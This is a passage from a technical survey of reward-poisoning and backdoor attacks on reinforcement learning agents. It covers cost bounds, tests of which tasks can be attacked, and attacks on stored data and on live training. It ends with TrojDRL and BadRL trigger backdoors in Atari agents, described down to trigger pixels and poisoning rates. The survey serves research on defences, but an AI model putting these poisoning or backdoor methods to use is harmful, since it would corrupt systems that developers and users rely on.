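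A non-adaptive attack is slow because the attacker has to wait for the agent to reach the target state by chance. Once the agent has learned to go right, it moves left only when it explores, which happens on 5% of steps if it acts at random on 10% of them. If it starts near the goal, each additional square on the way to the wall multiplies the expected wait by about 19. An adaptive attacker can lead the agent to a target state by rewarding each step toward it. The attacker begins with the target states furthest from the start, so that the actions it has already taught don't stop the agent from reaching the next target.

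The adaptive attack also benefited from the experiments' high learning rate of 0.9. At a rate of 0.01, reversing the same preference in one update would take a perturbation 90 times as large. Under a tight cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

The theory guarantees that an adaptive attack takes polynomial time, but only under several conditions. The cap must be large enough never to restrict the attack, a level that the paper calls Δ4 and found by simulation to be 1 in the five-square game. For an agent that explores with probability ε, the number of steps in disagreement is then at most

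k|S||A|H / (1 − ε) + (|A| / (1 − ε)) × (|A| / ε)ᵏ × D,

where k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode and D is the time needed to travel between the two most distant states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. The bound is therefore polynomial only if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, and if travel times and episode lengths are also polynomial, as they are in grid-like tasks. For non-adaptive attacks, the exponential figure is an upper bound supported by the example of the chain. It doesn't prove that every non-adaptive attack is slow in every task.

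Effective adaptive attacks can be hard to find. In tests on two chains and a 10 × 10 grid, attacks that reinforcement learning discovered from scratch never enforced every target action. When the search started from a hand-designed attack, the resulting attack enforced one of the grid's target policies in about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-designed attack.

All the attacks in the five-square game also worked at a cap of 0.1, well below Δ3. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that their thresholds are not tight. For a fixed attack, solving the Bellman equation with the most favourable perturbations gives an exact threshold of about 0.103, which is lower than 0.132. A fixed attack at 0.1 should therefore fail eventually. It probably succeeded within 100,000 steps because the agent visits square 1 so rarely that early errors in its estimates there can last for the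 whole run.

### When the total cost is limited

A cap on each perturbation does not determine the total perturbation an attack requires. In the two-action task, the attack that needs only 0.10 per step alters the reward on every step. An attacker who lowers only A's rewards must lower each by more than 0.20. But with 10% random exploration, the agent chooses A on only 5% of steps after it switches away from A, so the average perturbation per step falls from 0.10 to about 0.01.

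Theories of total perturbation usually assume a no-regret learner, one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. Such a learner tries inferior actions less and less often. If an attacker changes only the rewards of non-target actions, making them all look worse than the target actions, the total perturbation therefore grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of episodes.

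*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu et al., 2022) shows that reward poisoning can always make the agent learn the attacker's target policy if the altered rewards can take any value. The attacker gives every non-target action a penalty large enough to outweigh anything the agent could earn afterwards. Against algorithms that learn at the best possible rate, the total change to the rewards grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as much training raises it about tenfold. The attacker doesn't need to know the task or the algorithm in advance.

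The result changes if altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like the true ones. In a counterexample with two states and episodes of two steps, the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, while switching gives 1 in either. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, and changes only the rewards for switching. Starting from state 1, staying twice gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Switching first and then staying gives at least 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, even if the attacker cuts the reward for switching to zero, so no attack of this kind can make always staying the best policy.

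The two restrictions together protect the agent. An attacker willing to alter every reward could set the reward to 1 for each target action and 0 for any other, which would make any target policy the best one without leaving the permitted range. But the attacker would have to keep doing this in almost every episode, so the total amount of tampering would grow in proportion to the length of training. Rangi and colleagues show that this total falls to about the square root of the number of episodes if the attacker can also replace the agent's actions. Whenever the agent picks a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of zero.

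### Shared features

An attacker faces another obstacle when an agent uses the same parameters to estimate the value of different actions. Wang, Xu and Wang studied this in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021). Bandits are tasks with only one state. In a linear bandit, each action has a known list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent learns the weights, so altering one reward also affects its estimates for other actions.

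In one example, an agent chooses among three actions with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are 1 and 1, so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1. Suppose an attacker wants the agent to choose the first action almost always, while the total change to the rewards grows sublinearly with the number of rounds. The agent will then see mostly true rewards for that action, which fix its estimate of the second weight at 1. If its estimate of the first weight is w, its estimated rewards are 2 + w for the second action and 2 − w for the third. At least one of these is 2 or more for any w, so the first action, with an estimated reward of 1, can't rank highest.

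If the third action didn't exist, the attacker could make the agent estimate w as −2, and the agent would then value the second action at 0. If each action had its own estimate, the attacker could always lower the others one by one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the structure of some tasks protects them, even when the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defence.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this idea to tasks with many states. They study linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has a known list of d features. The rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features, so the Q-values are too. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

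Their test for whether an attacker can enforce a target policy at sublinear cost is a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The program looks for false reward weights that put the target action ahead of every other action by at least ε in every state that the target policy visits. It has to respect two constraints:

- The false reward for each target action must equal the true one, so that the attacker pays nothing while the agent follows the target policy.
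- The length of the vector of false weights can be at most √d, which keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

The gap, ε*, is the largest ε that the program can achieve. The attack is possible if and only if ε* is positive.

If the gap ε* is positive, the attacker uses the false weights to set the reward whenever the agent departs from the target policy. Each departure is then worse for the agent by at least ε*, so the number of departures is at most the agent's total regret divided by ε*, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Each change to the reward is also bounded, so the total change is sublinear in the number of episodes. A smaller gap requires a larger total change because the agent takes longer to learn that departures are worse.

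The argument in the other direction resembles the one for bandits. Suppose an attack of sublinear cost made the agent follow the target policy in almost every episode. The true rewards for the target actions would far outweigh the false ones, so the agent's estimates for those actions would be nearly correct, but it would still have to prefer them to all the others. Its estimates would then give a set of false weights that satisfies the program, which is impossible if the gap is negative.

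Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task with no positive gap intrinsically robust. The term applies to one target policy at a time, so a task may resist one target and be vulnerable to another. An attacker who can alter rewards in every episode may still succeed. The proof shows only that at least one no-regret algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists every attack that alters the rewards little overall. LSVI-UCB fits Q-values by linear regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The proof uses a version that strengthens the regression's regularisation as training goes on, whereas the original keeps it constant.

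The program also covers the example of Rangi and colleagues, where the gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. To connect it with Δ3, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace the limit on the weights with a cap of Δ on each perturbation and obtain

ε* = 2(Δ − Δ3) / (1 + γ),

which is positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δ3. This is the lead that the construction behind Δ3 gives the target action, and it isn't always the largest lead possible. In the two-action task with a cap of 0.2, the formula gives about 0.01, but lowering A and raising B by the full 0.2 puts B ahead by 0.2. If the attacker must leave B's rewards alone, as the program requires, the cap has to exceed 0.20 instead of 0.19. The formula therefore reproduces the earlier sufficient condition but does not close the gap between the bounds.

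The paper's black-box attack first steers the agent towards the target policy and records what happens, then uses those records to design the lasting penalties. Under several conditions on the data and the learner, the total attack cost grows no faster than the number of episodes raised to the power 3/4. If the calculation fails, the procedure labels the task non-attackable. This label means only that the procedure found no guarantee of success, so a different attack might still work.

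### Tests on simulated control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network to learn features that make a task approximately linear. They applied the program to the result and ran the attack for up to 20,000 episodes. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated robot learns to run forwards, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the agent to hold the pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid, the attacker wanted to keep the agent from reaching its goal.

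Each learning run produced somewhat different features, so the same task could be attackable in one run and robust in another. The researchers collected 100 attackable and 100 robust versions of every task. They checked whether the total perturbation levelled off compared with a straight line fitted to the start of training, and whether the agent ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table gives the percentage of versions in which each outcome matched the prediction.

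| Task | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: target behaviour learned | Robust: cost kept rising | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The predictions were usually right, but the attacker still got the desired behaviour in 7% to 12% of the versions classed as robust. More importantly, the robust and attackable versions were different approximations of the same game. The results support using the program to test an agent that learns with a given set of features. They don't show whether Half-Cheetah itself is safe, and the paper says its characterisation may offer no guarantee for the original, non-linear task.

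The verdict can also be sensitive to errors in the features. In a separate test, the researchers generated linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions and added noise to their parameters. When the gap was more than 0.1 from zero, noise in the reward weights almost never changed the verdict. When the gap was closer to zero, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities made no difference, but even a little noise in the features often reversed the verdict. A developer who has to learn the features from data would face this kind of error.

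### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The proof behind Δ1 and Δ2 assumes that each update changes only one estimate. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and raising one may lower another, so the attacked agent's estimates are no longer guaranteed to stay between those of the two imaginary agents. The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state again and again, which is impossible in a video game with more screens than any agent could visit. Finally, it assumes that learning rates shrink towards zero, but deep agents often keep theirs well above zero, so individual perturbations can continue to change the policy.

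Even if the thresholds applied, a developer would need to know the margins under Q* to calculate them. Estimating those margins is a large part of what the agent is trained to do, and estimates made from poisoned rewards would be unreliable.

The results for linear MDPs allow shared parameters but assume fixed features. A deep network learns its features during training, partly from the false rewards, so an attack could change the structure that was supposed to make a task robust. The guarantees of sublinear cost also assume a no-regret learner. DQN and PPO are not guaranteed to be no-regret in general, and an agent that always takes a fixed share of random actions can't be, because it never stops making mistakes.

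*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that when TD(λ) estimates the values of a fixed policy with linear approximation, false rewards cause an error of at most a constant times the size of the attack. This bound doesn't cover agents that change their policy as they learn, and even a small error in the values can reverse an agent's choice where the margin between actions is small.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a DQN that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart. Subtracting 1.1 from every reward turned the usual +1 per step into −0.1, so the agent got a higher total reward by letting the pole fall. An adaptive attack ruined the agent's performance much faster than this constant shift. To make the adaptive attack manageable, they froze every layer except the last, so the agent learned only linear weights on fixed features.

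## Attacks that change the agent's whole policy

Some attacks change how an agent acts throughout a task, rather than only when it sees a trigger. Researchers have tested them on small grid games and on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a robot run. The simplest case is an agent that learns from stored data.

### The smallest change to a stored data set

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied an agent that learns from a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then computes the best policy for the task it has estimated. The attacker knows this procedure and can change any recorded reward by any amount. To find the smallest change that makes the agent learn a target policy π†,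 the attacker solves this problem:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a.

r⁰ is the list of recorded rewards, r is the altered list, and Q stands for the values the agent will compute from the altered data. The constant ε is a small margin that rules out ties. The bars stand for a measure of the overall change, such as the sum of the absolute changes or the square root of the sum of their squares.

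When the agent uses a table of values, the problem has a solution for any target policy. The attacker can choose a Q-value of ε for every target action and 0 for every other action, then use the Bellman equation to find rewards that produce those values. The rewards are (1 − γ)ε for a target action and −γε for any other, or 0.1 and −0.9 when ε is 1 and γ is 0.9. This solution may change the rewards more than necessary, but the problem is convex, so standard software can find the smallest change that works.

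In one example with two states, staying gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, and the data set holds one record of each action in each state. The smallest attack that makes the agent always move, with a lead of 1 over staying, sets both rewards for staying to 0 and both rewards for moving to 1. Ma and colleagues compared this with potential-based shaping that used each state's value as its potential. Shaping also changed each reward by 1, but it lowered all four, so the agent still learned to stay.

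If the attacker minimises the largest change to any single reward, that change lies between (1 − γ) / 2 and (1 + γ) / 2 times the largest margin the target policy has to overcome, with ε added to the margin. The same factors appear in the thresholds Δ2 and Δ3, which Zhang and colleagues derived for live training a year later. If the attacker minimises the sum of the changes instead, ten times as many records of every move make both bounds ten times as large, because the agent averages over the records and the attacker has to shift that average.

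The table shows the results of three larger experiments. Each size is the square root of a sum of squares.

| Task | What the attacker wanted | Size of the change | Size of the original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game with costly squares | A different route | 2.64 | 21.61 |
| Grid game with two goals | The more distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Simulated vehicle | A different stopping point | 0.73 | 112.94 |

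In the grid games, the attack raised rewards along the target route and lowered them along the original one. The changes were generally larger near the start, where rewards contribute more to the Q-values that decide the route. The vehicle's data set had 400 records, so the attack changed a typical reward of about 5.6 by only about 0.04. The change was probably so small because the target policy was close to the original. Both policies responded to position and speed in almost the same way, but the target policy added a constant push that moved the stopping point by one unit.

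These agents used a table or a linear controller rather than a neural network. They also learned from a fixed dataset, so the attacker had to outweigh every record already in it. In live training, an attacker can change what the agent does next and therefore what data it collects.

### Choosing which batches to poison

In 2020, Sun and colleagues designed an attack on policy-gradient agents during live training. These agents update their policy after each batch of experience. The attacker can poison only a fixed number of batches, and the root-mean-square perturbation within a batch has a fixed limit. The attacker must choose which batches to poison and how to alter the rewards in them.

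The attacker keeps a copy of the agent to work out how to alter the rewards. They try small changes to a batch of rewards, run the agent's update on the copy, and keep adjusting the rewards in the direction that most lowers the new policy's expected return. They estimate that return with a separate critic trained on the true rewards, because the agent's own critic learns from the false ones.

The attacker then compares the policies that the copy would learn from the poisoned batch and from the clean batch. A large difference means the agent is vulnerable at that point in training. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest perturbation that changes the resulting policy by more than a given amount. If the attacker has 10 attacks left for the next 100 batches, they poison the current batch only if its predicted effect ranks in the top 10% so far.

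The researchers tested the attack on four policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, in five simulated control tasks, and averaged the results over ten runs. The attack lowered returns more than random perturbations did, which sometimes raised them. Choosing vulnerable batches worked better than choosing batches at random in almost every case. In two of the tasks, a targeted version led the agent to move right whatever the state.

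The attacker plans only one update ahead because it cannot know what data the agent will collect later. The attack also needs a lot of computation. Its "black-box" version doesn't use the agent's parameters, but the attacker must still know which algorithm the agent uses.

### Training the agent on a false task

Xu and colleagues removed that requirement in an attack framework published in 2023. Their attacker uses one false reward function throughout training, as in the fixed attacks described earlier. Any competent algorithm should therefore learn a near-optimal policy for the false task it defines. The attacker can predict this outcome without modelling the algorithm, and needs only a false task whose best policies do badly in the true one.

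The paper describes three attacks of this kind. Two use a policy π† that the attacker generates at random. The distance d(a, π†(s)) between the agent's action and that policy's action ranges from 0 to 1. When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the distance is 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they don't. For continuous actions, such as forces on a robot's joints, the attacker also chooses a radius ρ.

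| Attack | Perturbation δ |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | A fixed amount, either Δ or −Δ throughout, with probability p; otherwise 0 |
| Action evasion | −Δ if d(a, π†(s)) < ρ; otherwise 0 |
| Action inducing | −Δ if d(a, π†(s)) ≥ ρ; otherwise 0 |

The uniformly random attack is weak because it amounts to a constant shift in reward of size pΔ, which can change the best policy only by favouring longer or shorter episodes. Even then, the best policy stays the same if the shift favours long episodes in a task where lasting longer already earns more, or short episodes in a task where finishing sooner already earns more.

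A shift in the harmful direction may still be too small to change the agent's policy. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task from the previous section, the shift must lower the average reward by more than the usual 1 per step before falling gives the agent more reward than staying upright. The researchers limited perturbations to 5 and the poisoned fraction to 20%, so a uniformly random attack could lower the average reward by at most 1.

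The action evasion attack penalises one action in each state, so the agent learns a policy that never takes it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a maze with a single route to the exit. If the attacker penalises a random direction at every point, the penalised direction will probably be the correct one at some junction, and an agent that avoids it can never get out. In an open space, however, the agent can take a short detour around any penalised direction and lose very little.

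The action-inducing attack works better in the open space. It penalises every action except the one the random policy would take, so the agent learns to copy that policy and is unlikely to reach the exit. Which attack does more harm depends on whether the task has many good solutions or only a few.

### Why a small fraction is enough

Both attacks penalise actions that the agent learns to avoid. After that, as in the two-action task, the attacker has to alter a reward only when the agent explores.

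Suppose an agent chooses among four actions and, after it has learned, still acts at random on 10% of steps. An action evasion attack penalises one of the four actions, so the attacker alters the reward on 2.5% of steps. An action inducing attack penalises the other three, so the attacker alters the reward on 7.5% of steps. At the start of training, when the agent acts entirely at random, these figures are 25% and 75%.

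Xu and colleagues express this as a bound. Suppose that, with probability 1 − q, the agent takes a suboptimal action on at most a share x of training steps. When actions come from a list, the expected poisoned fraction is at most

(1 − q)x + q.

If x is 5% and q is 1%, the attacker alters at most 5.95% of steps. The bound holds only if the penalty is large enough to make every penalised policy worse than the best unpenalised one. It also assumes that the algorithm learns the false task efficiently, which nobody has proved for deep reinforcement learning in general. In tests on MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the agents rarely took penalised actions after the first few rounds of training.

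An attacker with a strict budget can run out of alterations before the agent learns to avoid the penalised actions. An attacker who can alter 1% of 120,000 steps has 1,200 alterations. Against an agent that begins by choosing at random among four actions, an action inducing attack would use them up in about 1,600 steps and an action evasion attack in about 4,800. If the agent has not learned to avoid the penalised actions by then, the true rewards it receives afterwards will undo the attack's effect.

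Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy in the true task the best one in the false task, but this attack also requires the attacker to keep altering rewards even when the agent does exactly what the attacker wants. When the attacker could alter rewards on at most 1% of steps, by any amount, the attack lowered one agent's score in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, only from 3,502 to 3,157. Another agent scored 3,521 under the attack and 3,496 without it.

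### Results on eight control tasks

Xu and colleagues tested their attacks on eight simulated control tasks:

- Four have a short list of actions: CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft).
- Four have continuous actions: the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer.

None is an Atari game, although LunarLander resembles an old arcade game.

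The researchers tested six algorithms, including two variants of DQN on the first four tasks. Dueling DQN estimates a state's value separately from the advantages of its actions, and double dueling DQN also reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy estimates. For the robots, they used PPO and three actor-critic methods with a replay memory. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy that outputs one definite action. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two critics' predictions. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

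Training lasted between 80,000 and 600,000 steps, and the attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of them. The individual perturbations were large. The researchers limited each one to between 3.3 and 6.7 times the range of average rewards per step, which is the gap between the best and worst possible returns divided by the maximum episode length. They also limited the total perturbation in each episode to between 0.5 and 1.25 times the gap in returns for seven tasks, and to twice the gap for MountainCar.

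Each score is the true return of the best policy found in a run, averaged over ten runs. This measure favours the agent, because one good policy early in training counts even if the attack ruins all later ones. The score reported for the uniformly random attack is from the more effective of the two signs tried.

The paper presents most results as graphs but gives exact scores for Hopper, where the range of poisoned fractions was lower. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 scored 3,502. Each perturbation had a magnitude of 25.

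| Algorithm | Attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Uniformly random | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC | Action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC | Action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3 | Uniformly random | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3 | Action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3 | Action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

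When the attacker could alter the rewards on 2% of steps (12,000 of 600,000), the action evasion attack left both agents almost unable to hop, while the uniformly random attack had no effect on SAC and a modest one on TD3. All the attacks had the same limits on the fraction of steps and the size of each perturbation, so the difference came from which rewards the attacker altered. A well-trained agent in Hopper earns a reward of about 3.5 per step, so each penalty cancelled the reward for about seven good steps.

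The action inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1%. Some of this difference may be chance, because the runs varied widely. The reported spread of SAC's scores under this attack was 1,118 at 1% and 628 at 2%. The paper calls these figures variances, but their size suggests they are standard deviations.

The uniformly random attack sometimes hurt performance. In HalfCheetah, altering 1% of rewards lowered DDPG's score from 9,341 to 6,622 and TD3's from 9,610 to 7,694. Every HalfCheetah episode has the same length, so the attack didn't change which policy was best. The large, rare perturbations probably added noise that made learning harder.

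In most of the tests, the uniformly random attack was the least effective of the three. Action evasion damaged DDPG in HalfCheetah much more than action inducing did, but action inducing did more damage to dueling DQN in MountainCar.

Both attacks failed against dueling DQN in LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may not have learned the false task as efficiently as their theory assumes. The penalty may also have been too small. LunarLander had the smallest limit relative to its range of rewards, and a penalty of 4 per step is small compared with the 100 points the agent gains for landing safely or loses for crashing. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

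Agents usually performed much worse when action evasion penalised the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one, but this requires the attacker to already have a good policy for the task. The researchers also compared action evasion with the less informed version of Sun and colleagues' attack, using PPO in Swimmer and the type of limit that Sun and colleagues' attack was designed for. The figures are average returns over all of training.

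| Attack | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| Sun and colleagues | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, medium policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

Action evasion with a random policy also took 135.7 seconds to compute, compared with 7,049.5 for the older attack. The comparison covers only one task, Swimmer, which this implementation of PPO learned poorly even without an attack. Still, the result shows that an attacker can do serious damage without predicting each of the agent's updates.

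### Steering the agent towards a chosen policy

The action inducing attack makes an agent imitate a random policy, but an attacker could use a policy of their own choice. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea into what they call the adaptive target attack. Its perturbation is

δ = −Δ × d(a, π†(s)).

For actions from a list, this is the same rule as in the action inducing attack. For continuous actions, the penalty is proportional to the distance from the target action, so the agent gets a better reward as its action gets closer to the target. Despite its name, the attack is non-adaptive in the sense used earlier, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

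Xu and Singh compared this with a fixed penalty for actions outside a given radius of the target action. With a small radius, the agent may rarely find an action that avoids the penalty, and with a large one, it can settle on an action far from the target. The fixed penalty gave worse results at every radius they tried.

The measure of success was the average distance between the agent's actions and the target policy's actions over all of training. The targets were a random policy, an expert policy and a medium policy that performed between the two. Each table cell gives the average distance without the attack, then with it.

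| Task and algorithm | Δ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack brought the agent closer to the target policy in every case. In Acrobot, the agent took the random policy's action on 98% of steps, up from 32%. The effect was weaker in Walker2d, where the average distance from the expert policy was still 0.30. These averages include early training, before the agent had learned what to do, so they understate how closely it followed the target later.

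The expert policies were harder to teach than the random ones, even though they suit the true task. Xu and Singh do not explain why. A randomly generated network may choose similar actions in most states, which would make it easy to copy.

The average perturbation per step is Δ times the average distance. In Acrobot, with a random target, it was 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. In Walker2d, with an expert target, it was 30 × 0.30 = 9.0, about twice the expert policy's reward of 4.6 per step. The attacker also alters nearly every reward in the continuous tasks, because the agent almost never matches the target action exactly. The poisoned fraction can therefore be close to 100% in these tasks even when each perturbation stays well below its limit for much of training.

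Xu and Singh also tested attackers that had to stop once their total perturbation reached a fixed budget. If the budget was not too small, agents in MountainCar and HalfCheetah kept acting much like the target policy long after the attack ended, and their average distance from that policy rose again only slowly. By the end of the attack, the agents rarely took other actions, so they rarely received the true rewards from which they could have learned that those actions were better.

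A comparison attack on MountainCar added Δ to the reward for each target action and subtracted Δ for any other. It altered every reward, so it used up the same budget much earlier. Once the budget ran out, the agent received true rewards for the target actions it was taking, and these were lower than the inflated rewards it had learned from. The agent abandoned the target policy sooner and faster.

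### What later work changed

Ma and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation to stored data, which neither black-box attack does. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) adapts that search to live training. The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it estimates the best perturbations from the agent's experience and refines them as training continues.

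The attacker can also replace the next state in a record with another state that the same action could have reached. Li and colleagues penalize the attacker for each kind of tampering. When the penalty for false states is higher, the attack uses fewer of them and changes the rewards by larger amounts. In a small maze, a Q-learning agent learned the target route, and its Q-values for the target actions were higher than those for the alternatives by the intended margin of 1. The agent did not have to explore, because it received a record of every action in every state at each round. Li and colleagues did not test deep reinforcement learning or prove that the method always converges.

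Other researchers have extended attacks on stored data to deep reinforcement learning. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the policy contrast attack, which alters the rewards in a data set so that good policies look poor and poor ones look good. The attack is black-box, meaning the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm will learn from the data.

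*When Critics Disagree* (2026) presents an attack on SAC, in a simulated wireless control system, that targets the periods when learning is most sensitive. SAC trains two critics, and the attacker identifies these periods by the disagreement between them. During those periods, the attacker subtracts a limited amount from the reward with probability p, so the poisoned fraction is p times the share of steps that fall within those periods. Sun and colleagues' attack also chooses when to act based on the learner's vulnerability, but it measures vulnerability with a simulated update instead of the critics' disagreement.

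In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, whose test for attackable tasks appeared in the previous section, used Xu and Singh's attack as a baseline. They also considered an attacker who would accept any of several similar target policies. This attacker may succeed even when it cannot make the agent learn the exact target. A single calculation can check all the acceptable policies only if they visit the same states. Otherwise, false rewards designed for one policy may lead the agent into states where the attacker cannot control what it learns.

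Researchers have also studied attacks on systems with more than one learner. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites attacks on teams of agents and on federated reinforcement learning, in which several participants train separately and combine their updates. A poisoned participant can affect the others through the combined update, even if the others' rewards have not been tampered with.

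## Backdoor attacks in Atari and other games

A backdoor attacker wants the agent to play normally until a trigger appears and then to take an action the attacker has chosen. Researchers have planted backdoors in Atari agents by altering as little as 0.002% of training steps. The attacks in the previous section typically needed to alter around 1% to do serious damage, and they did not have to preserve the agent's normal play.

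### Why so few altered steps are enough

An attacker who wants to change the agent's whole policy has to outweigh the true rewards for the same actions in the same states. A backdoor attacker mostly avoids this by adding a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of the screen, to a few training states. The trigger rarely appears otherwise, so nearly everything the agent learns about triggered states comes from the attacker.

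A trigger greatly reduces how much an attacker must change each reward. In the two-action task, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.8. Without a trigger, an attacker who alters 0.025% of B's rewards must add more than 800 to each one to make B the better action. If the attacker instead shows a trigger on 0.025% of steps and raises B's reward only on those steps, adding anything above 0.2 is enough to make B the better action when the trigger is present. This is because the triggered state has its own Q-values and the attacker controls every reward for B in that state.

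In principle, the attacker's two aims need not conflict either. In *BadRL* (2024), Cui, Han and colleagues prove that if triggered states never occur naturally, some policy takes the attacker's action in the triggered states the attacker targets and plays optimally everywhere else. The proof also requires each targeted state to have a unique best action.

A neural network may still fail to learn that policy. A triggered screen differs from an ordinary one by only a few pixels, so training on ordinary screens also makes the network more likely to take its usual action on triggered ones. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples for the network to learn and retain the trigger. In a long training run, even a very small fraction provides many examples, since 0.025% of 80 million states is 20,000.

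### Fixed rewards in Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with TrojDRL, on agents trained with a close relative of A3C. They used six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel grey square in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game happens. The attacker added it at regular intervals to 20,000 of the 80 million states in a training run, or one in 4,000.

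In half of the triggered states, the strong attacker forces the target action and sets the reward to +1. In the other half, the attacker forces a different action and sets the reward to −1. The weak attacker cannot change the agent's actions, and only sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. Both attackers' rewards stay within the range of the game's own rewards, which the agent receives on a scale from −1 to 1.

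The −1 matters because a reward given for every action cancels out when the advantages are computed. When Kiourti and colleagues left out the −1 in Breakout, the attack failed.

In their untargeted attack, the attacker forces a random action in each triggered state and always sets the reward to +1, so the agent learns to act almost at random when it sees the trigger. This required poisoning more states, between 80,000 and 320,000 depending on the game, or 0.1% to 0.4% of the total. Because the false rewards favour no action over another, the forced actions probably account for much of the effect.

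The targeted agents took the attacker's action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. In the 2019 experiments on Breakout, a backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive triggered states under the strong attack and 26 under the weak one. The ball takes about 20 states to return to the paddle, so these agents typically missed it almost at once. A normally trained agent lasted 723 states with the trigger on screen and 613 without it, so the trigger square itself did no harm.

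A 2020 version of the paper gives results for five of the games. The table shows the average number of consecutive triggered states before the agent lost a life, and the score it gained in that time.

| Game | Strong attack | Weak attack | Untargeted attack | Clean agent | Score gained: strong attack | Score gained: clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 32 | 822 | 1 | 250 |
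| Q*bert | 34 | 35 | 68 | 570 | 70 | 7,890 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 124 | 274 | 10 | 220 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 102 | 221 | 2 | 161 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 446 | 664 | 0 | 13,870 |

Time to failure is a poor measure in Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a building. The backdoored agents survived for a long time but scored no points, presumably because they had stopped climbing. In Space Invaders, survival times varied so widely that the gap between the weakly attacked agent and the clean agent is hard to interpret, though the backdoored agent again scored far less.

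An attack's success depended on when the states were poisoned as well as how many were. In Breakout, poisoning 20,000 states worked when the attacker spread them over the whole run, but failed when they were concentrated at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Later training on ordinary states may have erased the backdoor when the poisoning came at the beginning or in the middle. Poisoning a million states, or 1.25%, also failed, because the agent didn't learn to play the game properly.

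### Choosing which states to poison

TrojDRL poisons at regular intervals, whether or not a wrong action would matter at that moment. A wrong move in Breakout costs little while the ball is far from the paddle. Cui and colleagues therefore give each state an attack value:

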